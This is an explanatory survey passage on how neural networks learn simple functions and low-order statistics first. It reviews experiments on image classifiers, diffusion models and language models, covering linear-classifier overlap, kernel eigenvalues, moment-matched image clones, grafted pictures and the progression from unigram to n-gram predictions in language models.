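Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can explain. Comparing accuracies is not enough, since two classifiers that are each right 75 percent of the time may be right about different pictures. The researchers instead used *mutual information*, $I(F;Y)$, which measures how much the network's answer $F$ reveals about the correct label $Y$. They subtracted the part that remains once the answer $L$ of the linear classifier is known:

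$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L)$$

If this equals $I(F;Y)$, the network's answer adds nothing to the linear one.

They trained networks on four binary classification tasks, three with images and one with synthetic data. When each network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained between 74 and 80 percent of the network's performance, while a random classifier of the same accuracy explained between 2 and 52 percent. The gap was smallest on MNIST, at 79 versus 52 percent. With further training, the networks learned more but kept what they shared with the linear classifier.

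Even early in training, the network's own boundary may be very irregular in regions that contain no data, as long as its answers agree with the linear ones where the data lie. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each smaller network explained the large network's performance up to a point and then levelled off, but the stages were less distinct for four and six layers.

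### From smooth boundaries to broad categories

Two of the tasks are relevant to whether a broad category has a simple boundary. Both divide CIFAR-10 pictures into two groups of equal size. The best linear classifier is about 75 percent accurate at separating animals from objects, and about 58 percent accurate at separating the first five classes in the list (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) from the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The categories in both tasks are about equally broad, with four or five classes a side, but the second split is arbitrary and separates cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks.

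The kernel gives a condition much like the one for canary, salmon, oak and rose, except that the network's own measure of similarity replaces the count of shared properties. Take two superclasses with two classes each, and one typical picture from each class. Let $K$ be 1 for a picture with itself, $a$ for two classes in the same superclass and $b$ for two classes in different ones. The eigenvalues are

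$$\lambda_{\text{superclass}} = 1 + a - 2b, \qquad \lambda_{\text{class}} = 1 - a$$

where $\lambda_{\text{class}}$ belongs to the contrast between the two classes within a superclass. The superclass contrast has the larger eigenvalue exactly when $a > b$. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.4, and the network learns the broad distinction three times as fast.

Now suppose the classes are submarine, bicycle, whale and horse. Photographs of submarines and whales both tend to show a dark shape in blue water, while photographs of bicycles and horses tend to show a road or a field. If the look-alike pairs have a similarity of 0.6 and all other pairs 0.2, the contrast between sea and land has an eigenvalue of 1.2. "Vehicle or animal" has an eigenvalue of 0.4, the same as "submarine or whale", so the network learns the broad category no earlier than the narrow distinction.

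The smoothness of a class boundary is also hard to judge by eye. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs on a flower-shaped curve in a plane and trained a network to fit waves that ran along the curve. The network learned high-frequency waves more easily when the curve had more petals. A function that changes gradually across the plane can change rapidly along a winding curve, so the network could fit a high-frequency wave with a lower-frequency function. Similarly, a class boundary that seems intricate to someone sorting the photographs may be quite smooth in pixel space.

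### Simple features in place of complex ones

Under a fixed kernel, a model eventually learns every pattern with a positive eigenvalue, however slowly. But Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found cases in which networks learned a simple feature and never used the complex ones. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to predict the label from that feature as well as possible. In one artificial dataset, a boundary with one piece could separate the two classes along one coordinate. Each of the other 49 coordinates also predicted the label perfectly, but required four pieces because the classes alternated along it in five bands.

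To test which coordinates the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled coordinate values among the examples. Shuffling all 49 complex coordinates made no difference, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. A wide network ignored the complex coordinates even when there were 249 of them. Yet when the researchers removed the simple coordinate, the networks learned the others and reached 100 percent accuracy. The results were similar for images that stacked an MNIST digit (zero or one) on a CIFAR-10 vehicle (automobile or truck). Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, relied on the digit alone, although GoogLeNet could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only those.

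Gradient descent learns from errors, so once a simple feature predicts every label, little error remains from which to learn a complex one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in another experiment networks still relied on the simple feature when it was right only 95 percent of the time and every complex feature was always right. They scored about 95 percent on new examples but 98 percent or more on the training set, so they seem to have memorised the exceptions. These datasets are deliberately artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely. But it means that learning simple functions first does not guarantee that a network will ever learn the complex one.

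### Transformers and sensitivity

Frequency is hard to apply to text because words are discrete, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Research on transformers often uses *sensitivity* instead, which is the number of single-token changes to a given input that would change the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) treats sensitivity as a discrete measure of smoothness, and reports that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, learn functions of increasing sensitivity during training.

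Flipping any switch always changes the lamp with three switches, so its sensitivity is 3 for all eight settings, the maximum for a function of three inputs. The rule "all three switches are up" has a sensitivity of 3 for one setting, 1 for three settings and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.75. So by this measure too, a network should learn the narrow category first.

There are theoretical reasons to expect the bias. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer can fit highly sensitive functions only in very steep minima of the loss, where a small change in the weights spoils the fit. Fast waves are fragile in a similar way. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights is certain to have some inputs where changing any single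 token leaves the output the same. Even the task FIRST should then be practically impossible to learn, because its answer depends only on the first token and always changes when that token does. Yet transformers do learn FIRST at practical input lengths, so the theorem is little help in predicting which tasks a trained model will learn on short inputs.

Noise can make the bias permanent. Suppose each switch has a sensor that is wrong a quarter of the time. When all three sensors read "up", the chance that all three switches really are up is $0.75^3$, or 42 percent, so the best answer to "are all three up?" is always "no", a rule with zero sensitivity. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies such tasks, where a model trains on noisy inputs and should recover the rule for clean ones. Transformers did this for several commonly studied functions, but generally failed for randomly chosen functions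 of a few inputs, where the best rule for noisy data is often less sensitive than the true one. LSTMs also failed, but because they overfitted the training data.

Attention can also counteract spectral bias. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave a network a fixed set of waves at many frequencies and used attention to emphasise the useful ones. The network learned high frequencies faster than comparison networks given the same waves. These experiments involved fitting functions, reconstructing images and solving equations, and the sensitivity results concern strings of zeros and ones, so neither is direct evidence about a model that learns from ordinary text.

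### Does "simple" just mean "learned first"?

A sceptic could object that researchers define "simple" after seeing what networks learn, so the claim that "networks learn simple functions first" could never be false. The objection has some merit. Nakkiran and colleagues say that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. Shah and colleagues similarly complain that earlier work left the notion of simplicity vague.

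The best reply is to choose a measure of simplicity before training. The frequencies of the sine waves, the number of straight pieces and the sensitivity of a rule depend only on the task, so the experiments could have contradicted the prediction. The Jacobi method is an example of what a failed prediction would look like. One can also calculate kernel eigenvalues before training, from the starting weights, but they measure what is easy for a particular network to learn, which may not match anyone's idea of simplicity.

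Fixed measures of complexity can still disagree. A rule that copies one of three switches has an average sensitivity of 1, compared with 0.75 for "all three switches are up", so the copying rule is more complex by that measure. But it depends on only one input instead of three, which makes it simpler by most other definitions. The claim that simple functions are learned first therefore depends on the measure, and evidence for it under one measure does not necessarily support it under another.

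Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a more general measure, *description length*. To send someone the labels of $N$ images that they already have, one could send a rule and then the corrections to its predictions. If the rule takes $C$ bits and the corrections average $h$ bits per image, the total is $C + Nh$. A simple rule has a small $C$, but a more accurate rule has a smaller $h$, which matters more as $N$ grows. The better choice switches at

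$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{complex}} - C_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}} - h_{\text{complex}}}$$

For instance, if a rule based on colour takes 100 bits plus 0.6 per image, and one based on shape takes 2,100 bits plus 0.2 per image, the shape rule becomes the better choice above 5,000 images.

They tested this on handwritten digits, training networks to tell small digits from large ones. In one version, the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. As the training set grew, the networks switched from using colour to using shape, and they did so earlier when colour was less reliable. In another version, small watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The networks switched from shape to watermarks, and they did so later when there were more patterns. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points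 had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

The sceptic's objection applies to part of this method. Marty and colleagues estimate $C$ by training networks on more and more examples and adding up the excess error before they converge, so a rule counts as simple if networks learn it from few examples. However, they made these estimates on datasets with only one informative feature, then used them to predict what networks would do when several features competed, and that prediction could have been wrong. The prediction is about the number of training examples rather than training steps, so it does not directly give a learning order. With too few examples, a network might rely on colour however long it trained.

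## Low-order statistics first: tests on images

A network can learn to use more of the information in its data without computing a more complex kind of function. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that classifiers first distinguish inputs by low-order statistics, such as means and covariances, and use higher-order statistics only later in training. They called this the *distributional simplicity bias*.

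### Means, covariances and higher moments

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Averaging each number over the images in a class gives the class *mean*, which for airplanes would look like a blur, probably a bluish one. The *covariance* of two numbers is the average product of their deviations from their means, and there are about 4.7 million covariances, counting each number paired with itself. In general, a *moment* of order $k$ is the average product of $k$ deviations. There are about 4.8 billion moments of order three.

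A *cumulant* is what remains of a moment after subtracting the part that lower orders account for. In a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution. This makes Gaussians useful for testing how well a network can do with low-order statistics alone. Covariances can capture how neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, but sharp edges depend on higher-order cumulants.

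Refinetti and colleagues first worked through the bias in a single neuron. Its inputs formed two rectangles in a plane, one for each class, along with many coordinates of pure noise. Let $m$ be the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance within the classes. Early in training, the neuron's weights $w$ pointed along the difference in means, and then they turned to take the covariance into account:

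$$w \propto m \qquad\text{and later}\qquad w \propto \Sigma_w^{-1}m$$

For example, suppose two uncorrelated measurements differ between the classes by the same amount on average, but the first has four times the variance of the second. The early solution weights them equally, and the later one gives the second four times the weight of the first. In the rectangle task, fourth-order cumulants then turned the neuron's boundary further, towards the line that separates the classes perfectly. The boundary was a straight line throughout, so the neuron began using higher-order statistics without learning a more complex function.

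### The argument from the Taylor series

This calculation does not carry over easily even to a two-layer network. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give a more general argument, which starts by writing the loss $L$ for an input $x$ as a Taylor series around the mean input $\mu$. Averaging over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = \sum_{\alpha}\frac{(\partial^{\alpha}L)(\mu)}{\alpha!}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^{\alpha}\big]$$

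where $\alpha$ lists how many times each pixel value appears in a product. Each term is a moment of the data multiplied by a derivative of the loss, which measures how sensitive the network is to that combination of pixels. With only one pixel, the sum is

$$L(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \tfrac{1}{6}L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

If the terms up to order $k$ account for nearly all of the loss, changing the higher-order statistics will barely affect it.

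The equation is exact if the loss equals its Taylor series. The loss of a ReLU network does not, because ReLU has a corner at zero, but smooth functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely. The claim about learning order is a heuristic with two parts.

The first is that low orders dominate at the start of training. If a pixel deviates from its mean by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and all the derivatives equal 1, the terms of order two, three and four are about 0.031, 0.0026 and 0.0002. But in a CIFAR-10 picture the third order has about a thousand times as many terms as the second, which could easily outweigh the twelvefold drop in size. Belrose and colleagues expect the moments to shrink fast enough to offset this when pixels vary independently, but neighbouring pixels don't. They must also assume that the higher derivatives of an untrained network are reasonably well behaved.

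The second part is that training makes the higher-order terms important one order at a time. Belrose and colleagues say this seems natural, and suggest that gradient descent works on the low orders first because these account for more of the loss. They do not prove it, so the case for the bias in deep networks depends mainly on experiments.

### Training on imitations of CIFAR-10

Refinetti and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on several imitations of it, which they called clones. They started every run from the same weights and measured accuracy on real images. For the simplest of the clones below, they fitted a Gaussian to each class and sampled from it. The samples look like coloured noise but have the same mean and covariance as the real images in each class.

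| Training pictures | What they share with CIFAR-10 | Accuracy matches real training for |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Mean and covariance of each class | about 50 steps |
| Output of ten small image generators (WGANs), one per class | Also some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 steps |
| Output of a diffusion model (cifar5m) | Also more accurate higher-order statistics | about 2,000 steps |

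With 128 pictures per step, 50 steps cover about an eighth of the training set, and 2,000 steps make about five passes through it. During the first 50 steps, the network trained on real pictures was no more accurate than one trained only on coloured noise. The researchers found the same pattern in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which treats a picture as a sequence of patches.

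Refinetti and colleagues also tested whether the initial weights cause the bias. Random weights could do so because a unit that has them adds up thousands of pixel values, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve whatever the pixels' higher-order statistics are. The researchers repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 that had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and whose weights were large and strongly correlated. It learned faster but in the same order.

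The clones do not separate the effects of third-order statistics from those of fourth- or fifth-order ones. No distribution except a Gaussian has cumulants that are all zero above some order, so the researchers had to use image generators and rank them by realism. The WGAN and diffusion clones presumably differ in their third-order statistics. If the network used all of these statistics as soon as it went beyond the Gaussian, the two clones should have given different accuracies soon afterwards, but the accuracies stayed close for much longer. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each higher-order cumulant matters at that stage. Equal accuracy is also a loose standard, as it was in the comparison with linear classifiers.

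### Testing on altered pictures

Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training networks on real pictures and testing saved checkpoints on synthetic ones. This tests an ordinary network directly, without a second network trained on synthetic pictures. They reasoned that if a network relies on low-order statistics, giving a picture from one class the low-order statistics of another should change the network's answer to the second class, and removing higher-order information should do little harm to its performance. They also ran a version of the test on language models.

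For the first criterion, they edited, or "grafted", the pictures with methods from *optimal transport*, which finds the smallest average change that turns one distribution into another. To move the mean and covariance from $\mu_P, \Sigma_P$ to $\mu_Q, \Sigma_Q$, they applied

$$T(x) = A(x-\mu_P)+\mu_Q, \qquad A = \Sigma_P^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2}$$

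For a single pixel, $A$ is the ratio of the standard deviations. If the pixel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the old class, and a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the new one, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.8, because each value is one standard deviation above its class's mean. A milder edit changes the distribution of each pixel separately and leaves the correlations between pixels largely intact. When the researchers used it to give a photograph of a Pekinese dog the pixel statistics of goldfish, the grass became slightly darker and the fur reddish, but the picture still clearly showed a dog. They call this a first-order edit, although it changes every statistic of an individual pixel, not only its mean.

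For the second criterion, they generated *maximum-entropy* pictures, which are as random as possible given certain statistics. If the mean and covariance are given, the result is a Gaussian. If only the distribution of each pixel is given, the pixels vary independently. They also made versions that kept pixel values within the range of real pictures, and one that also matched third-order statistics. People can easily recognise the resulting handwritten digits, but the fake CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like their classes.

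The main networks, Swin Transformer V2 and the convolutional ConvNeXt V2, each trained for 65,536 steps. On the grafted CIFAR-10 pictures, an answer counted as correct if it named the class that supplied the statistics. Guessing would score 10 percent, and a network that ignored the edit would score less because it would keep naming the original class. On pictures with first-order edits, the networks scored above chance between about steps 16 and 4,096, with the highest scores near step 512. On pictures with second-order edits, ConvNeXt V2's score peaked at over 40 percent after 1,024 steps. Scores then declined, often to below 10 percent.

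Accuracy on the maximum-entropy pictures also rose and fell. It peaked earlier and at a lower level for pictures that matched only first-order statistics than for those that matched second-order ones. On some datasets, some networks briefly classified pictures with independent pixels more accurately than real ones. Model size had very little effect on any of these curves.

These step counts are not comparable with the 50 steps in the clone experiment. Belrose and colleagues used a different optimiser and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so it was still low at step 512.

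The results also depended on the dataset. With photographs of house numbers, no network ever did better than chance on the first-order pictures. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that the average brightness of a pixel is little help in identifying the digit. Networks can learn to use the mean first only if it differs enough between classes to help tell them apart.

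### Why the later fall matters

If the scores had only risen, they would not be evidence that the network had ever relied on means and covariances. Networks improve at most things during training, and one that recognises cats well might also recognise a crude imitation of a cat.

General improvement cannot explain the fall, because the networks got better at real pictures while getting worse at these. The grafted pictures are especially informative because they contain conflicting evidence. In the edited photograph of the Pekinese, the colours of individual pixels suggest a goldfish, but almost everything else suggests a dog. A network that labels it "goldfish" early in training and "dog" later has changed the kind of evidence it uses.

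The results on maximum-entropy pictures are still open to some doubt, because these pictures look unlike anything in the training set and a trained network may respond to them almost arbitrarily, whatever it has learned about means. The fall on grafted pictures is harder to dismiss, at least for mild edits that leave the subject recognisable. But it shows only that higher-order evidence came to outweigh the low-order evidence, and the network may well still use average colour when nothing else contradicts it.

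### Removing the low-order statistics

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested the bias another way, by removing low-order differences between classes from the training images. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which plots loss on new images against training set size. Giving every class the same mean made learning harder for all the architectures they tested. On CIFAR-10 with normalised pixels, the area grew by 19 percent for a simple fully connected network and 10 percent for Swin, but only 2 percent for ConvNeXt, about the size of the variation between runs.

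Equalising the classes' covariances as well as their means had mixed effects. Simple networks learned even more slowly. Swin and ConvNeXt learned very slowly for about 16 passes through the data, but then their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on unedited pictures. Because the edit differed between classes, it had left traces of the label in the higher-order statistics, which these networks learned to use. In most cases, learning was easier with a different method, which applied the same edit to every class, than with equalising the means alone.

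These experiments show that differences in means help networks learn, but not that networks learn them first. The accidental result is arguably better evidence about order. The traces of the label were present from the first step and strong enough to make the task easier than the original one, yet even modern networks took 16 passes to use them.

### Why higher-order patterns take longer to find

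Fourier analysis splits a picture into waves, each with an *amplitude*, or strength, and a *phase*, which determines where its crests lie. For pictures whose patterns are equally likely to appear anywhere, amplitudes determine the covariances, and phases carry only higher-order information, including edges. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) illustrates the difference by combining the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph. The result looks like a noisy picture of the bird.

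They then trained a two-layer network to distinguish small patches of cotton from patches of lace. Once the network began to learn, it did about equally well on ordinary test patches and on patches whose phases came from the other class, so it must have been using amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches. This differs from spectral bias because it compares amplitudes with phases at every frequency, rather than slow waves with fast ones.

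Theory explains the delay through the initial search for a pattern. Let $a$ measure how well a neuron's weights align with the pattern it needs to detect, from 0 for no alignment to 1 for perfect alignment. If the pattern first shows up in statistics of order $k$, the alignment initially grows as

$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto a^{k-1}$$

With $N$ pixels, random weights start with an alignment of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.01 for 10,000 pixels. The right-hand side is then 0.01 for a second-order pattern and 0.000001 for a fourth-order one. Alignment with a second-order pattern grows exponentially, like the modes of a linear network, while alignment with a fourth-order pattern barely changes for a long time. Ricci and colleagues proved that training a single neuron on artificial images that differ only in phase takes more than about $N^3$ examples, a threshold that rises eightfold when the number of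 pixels doubles.

Networks learn from real pictures much faster than this, and Ricci and colleagues found that the amplitudes are part of the reason. When they set all amplitudes to the same value, learning from phases began much later. When they gave both texture classes the natural amplitudes of one of them, it began sooner, even though amplitudes could no longer help to distinguish the classes. The same held for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet pictures in ten broad groups. In natural pictures a few slow waves are far stronger than the rest, which draws the weights towards a small set of directions. If the informative phases belong to strong waves, the network has far fewer directions to search, and the researchers' calculations, presented as a conjecture, suggest that the number of examples needed then grows only slightly faster than $N$. Besides being easier to learn, covariances may thus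 help a network find higher-order patterns.

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, measured how far the outputs of first-layer filters departed from a bell curve in three convolutional networks during ordinary training on ImageNet. Their measure, *excess kurtosis*, is a fourth-order statistic. It stayed near zero early in training and rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while edge-detecting filters were forming.

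*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn low-order patterns first only because these patterns are frequent in nature. This is hard to rule out for photographs, but it cannot explain the results for artificial data, where every image in one class carries the phase pattern and a neuron still needs a very large number of them to find it. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) also reports that networks learn cumulants in sequence when researchers control the higher orders directly.

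### Image generators

The same order appears outside classification. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from pictures and can then generate new ones by starting from pure noise. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 without labels. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from real pictures and from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance, but after that it did better on the real pictures. They found the same sequence with photographs of faces.

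A proof for a simplified model with one neuron shows that the number of examples needed to learn a covariance pattern grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. For a separate fourth-order pattern, it grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of pixels. But if the two patterns tend to occur together, the number needed for the fourth-order pattern also grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels.

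Models also learn the covariances in a certain order. According to *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, the time a simple diffusion model takes to learn a direction of variation is inversely related to a power of the variance along that direction. The model therefore learns high-variance directions, which tend to describe the overall layout, long before fine detail. Convolutional models behaved differently and quickly learned small patches first.

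### Statistics and categories

None of these experiments measured whether a network learns "animal" before "dog". The closest test came from Refinetti and colleagues, who split CIFAR-10 into two groups. One had cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses. The other had the four kinds of vehicle and birds, which they put with the ships because both often have a blue background. They trained a small convolutional network separately on the real pictures, on samples from two Gaussians (one per group) and on samples from ten Gaussians (one per original class). The networks trained on the two sets of samples matched the one trained on real pictures for the same number of steps. If the network had moved from the two groups to the ten classes before it used higher-order statistics, the match should have lasted longer with ten Gaussians. But the labels named only the two groups, so the task hardly required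 the network to tell the ten classes apart.

Low-order statistics can also favour a narrow category, such as the fly agaric, which has a red cap. A network that learns means first might recognise goldfish by their orange colour before it learns the general category of animals.

Whether a pattern is low-order also depends on how the image is represented. An edge is a higher-order pattern in pixels, but it would be first-order for a network that took the outputs of edge detectors as its inputs. Refinetti and colleagues suggest building clones from such features or from patches. They also suggest testing the bias on the full hierarchy of ImageNet, but they left this for later because it would require a separate image generator for each of 1,000 classes.

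## Word frequencies, then word pairs, then longer runs: language models

The simplest statistic of a text is how often each token occurs. A *unigram* model uses only these frequencies, so it gives "the" the same high probability everywhere, even right after another "the". A *bigram* model predicts each token from the previous token alone, and a *trigram* model from the previous two. In general, an *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last token of the run from the n − 1 before it. Building one is mostly counting. If "New" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of texts and "York" comes next 400 times, the bigram model gives "York" a probability of 0.4 after "New".

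Several groups have found that language models resemble a unigram model early in training, then a bigram model, then models of longer runs. It is less obvious than it sounds that they should start with frequencies. Take a language with only two symbols, in which A follows A with probability 0.9 and B follows B with probability 0.7. In the long run, three quarters of the symbols are A, because switches from A to B (0.75 × 0.1) balance switches from B to A (0.25 × 0.3) only at that proportion. The loss below is the average *surprisal* of the next symbol, where surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that symbol.

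| What the model uses | P(A) after A | P(A) after B | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (even guessing) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Symbol frequencies | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Transitions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

Learning the frequencies lowers the loss by 0.19 bits, and then learning the transitions lowers it by another 0.24. A model that learned the transitions directly would get the full reduction of 0.43 bits. If gradient descent simply made the largest reduction first, we would not expect it to stop at the frequencies.

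### Why the smaller saving can come first

Gradient descent changes the score of A after each symbol in proportion to the gap between the true and predicted probabilities, weighted by how often that symbol occurs. An untrained model predicts 0.5 everywhere. After A, which occurs 75 percent of the time, the gap is +0.4, so the push is +0.30. After B, which occurs 25 percent of the time, the gap is −0.2, so the push is −0.05. A model with a separate score for each previous symbol would start moving towards 0.9 and 0.3 immediately, and its probability of A after B would never rise above 0.5.

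But a network's initial internal states for A and B usually overlap, so correcting the prediction after one symbol also changes the prediction after the other. If a fraction ρ of each correction carries over, the score of A after B initially changes at a rate of

$$0.30\rho - 0.05$$

which is positive whenever ρ is more than one sixth. With ρ = 0.8, the probability of A after B rises from 50 percent to about 65 percent before it starts to fall towards 30. The flying salmon of the linear network was the same kind of temporary error. The network first learns what its contexts have in common, here that A is frequent, because every context contributes to it.

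The extreme case is an *output bias*, a number that a network adds to a token's score whatever the context. It can store a frequency on its own, so it starts learning at the first step, like the network with no hidden layer. To learn bigrams, a transformer needs at least two tables of weights. One turns the current token into a list of numbers (its *embedding*), and the other turns that list into scores for the next token. If both start small, each slows the other's learning, as in the two-layer linear network. Longer n-grams also need attention, because the model has to retrieve information from earlier tokens. Vocabulary size widens the gap further, since 50,000 tokens have 50,000 frequencies but 2.5 billion possible pairs, most of which are rare or never occur.

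This argument is based on arithmetic. The experiments on ordinary text described below track what models predict, but don't isolate the output bias. Some models have no output bias, though other constant terms can have the same effect.

### N-gram frequencies are moments

In images, the low-order statistics were means and covariances. Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are the corresponding statistics for text. Suppose the vocabulary is "apple" and "pear". Write each token as two numbers, with a 1 for the word that is present and a 0 for the other. The text "apple apple pear" becomes

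$$(1,0 \mid 1,0 \mid 0,1)$$

The average of any one of these numbers over many texts is the probability of that word at that position, so frequencies are first-order moments. Now multiply the number for "pear" at position 1 by the number for "apple" at position 3. The product is 1 only if both words are there, so its average is the probability of that combination:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_{1,\text{pear}}\;x_{3,\text{apple}}\big] = P(\text{token 1 is "pear" and token 3 is "apple"})$$

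Pair frequencies are thus second-order moments, triple frequencies third-order, and so on. These moments are averages of plain products, without first subtracting the means. A second theorem shows that if two collections of texts have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, their embeddings, which are what a network works with, have the same moments up to that order.

The theorem shows that learning "frequencies before pairs" in text is equivalent to learning "means before covariances" in images, though it doesn't cover the order in which networks learn. Its definition of n-gram is broader than usual because the tokens need not be adjacent. In the example, there is a gap between "pear" and "apple".

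### Tracking words during training

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two transformers (GPT-2 and BERT) and two LSTMs on books and Wikipedia articles. One model of each type predicted the next token, and the other filled in a missing token from the text on both sides. The researchers measured surprisal for 611 words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary at about 200 points in training. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to the model's best.

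Word frequency alone explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation in when the models learned words, but only about 1 percent in children. The models' first words included "a", "and" and "for", while the children's included "ball", "daddy" and "moo". This doesn't yet demonstrate a unigram stage, because a model that learned every word from its context could also learn frequent words earlier, since it would see them more often.

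The learning curves are better evidence. Many first moved towards the surprisal that a unigram model would give, even when this made the predictions worse. For example, "lollipop" is so rare that a unigram model gives it a lower probability than uniform guessing would, and the LSTM's surprisal for it rose above chance level before falling.

Chang and Bergen then compared the models' predictions for all kinds of tokens with the unigram and bigram predictions. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree:

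$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

All four models approached the unigram distribution and later moved away from it. Their divergence from the bigram predictions also fell during the unigram stage, but only to about the level that unigram frequencies alone would give, which is 3.86 bits for left-to-right prediction. This divergence kept falling as the models moved away from the unigram distribution, reached a minimum, and then rose. Chang and Bergen suggest that this order may come from the task itself, because the two transformers start with random position embeddings and so have no built-in preference for neighbouring tokens.

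Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to runs of up to five tokens. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights five times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of training text, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. The models' surprisals were most similar to a unigram model's around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens of text. Similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

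They also had the models complete short passages. At step 100, 99.8 percent of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5 percent of the completions contained the phrase "of the first", and most contained it at least twice. By step 10,000, the models generally wrote coherent sentences. The researchers used a setting that favours the most likely tokens, so these samples are more repetitive than the underlying predictions. The stages overlap, since the models were already producing stock phrases at the step where their overall predictions were closest to plain word frequencies.

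The five runs were most alike almost exactly when they matched the unigram distribution. They then drifted apart slightly, were least alike around the 5-gram stage, and converged again over the rest of training. Longer contexts apparently allow more varied solutions than unigram frequencies, which allow little variation.

### Text with nothing but n-gram statistics

A model can agree with a bigram model on ordinary text for many reasons. Belrose and colleagues used a stricter test, the textual counterpart of their maximum-entropy pictures. They counted tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens in the Pile, a large collection of English text, and generated nonsense text from the counts. Each token is drawn independently in the unigram text and depends only on the previous token in the bigram text. They then measured the loss on both kinds of text at successive checkpoints of Pythia, a family of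 models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, trained on the Pile.

The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The low point came earlier for unigram text. Changing the random seed made very little difference. A much slower learning-rate warmup, tested on two small models, had no consistent effect on the shape of the curves.

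The first fall and rise in loss match the results for pictures. Early on, the models predict nonsense text well when its only patterns are word frequencies or word pairs. They then learn to predict longer patterns, which this text lacks, and become less accurate on it. The loss on 3-gram text levelled off at about the same stage instead of rising.

Image classifiers showed no second fall. Belrose and colleagues attribute the language models' second fall to *in-context learning*, the use of patterns from earlier in the same text without any change to the weights. A model that has read a page of word salad can adapt its predictions to it. If this explains the second fall, loss should be lower late in a passage than early on. In the largest Pythia model, loss was about the same at every position early in training. By step 1,000 it had begun to decrease from the start of a unigram passage to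 its end, and after step 8,000 it did the same in bigram passages. The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence is correlational because nobody switched off in-context learning to see whether the second fall disappeared.

In the smaller models, the loss began to rise again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models have too little capacity to keep the early n-gram knowledge alongside what they learn later.

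### Transformers, Mamba and RWKV

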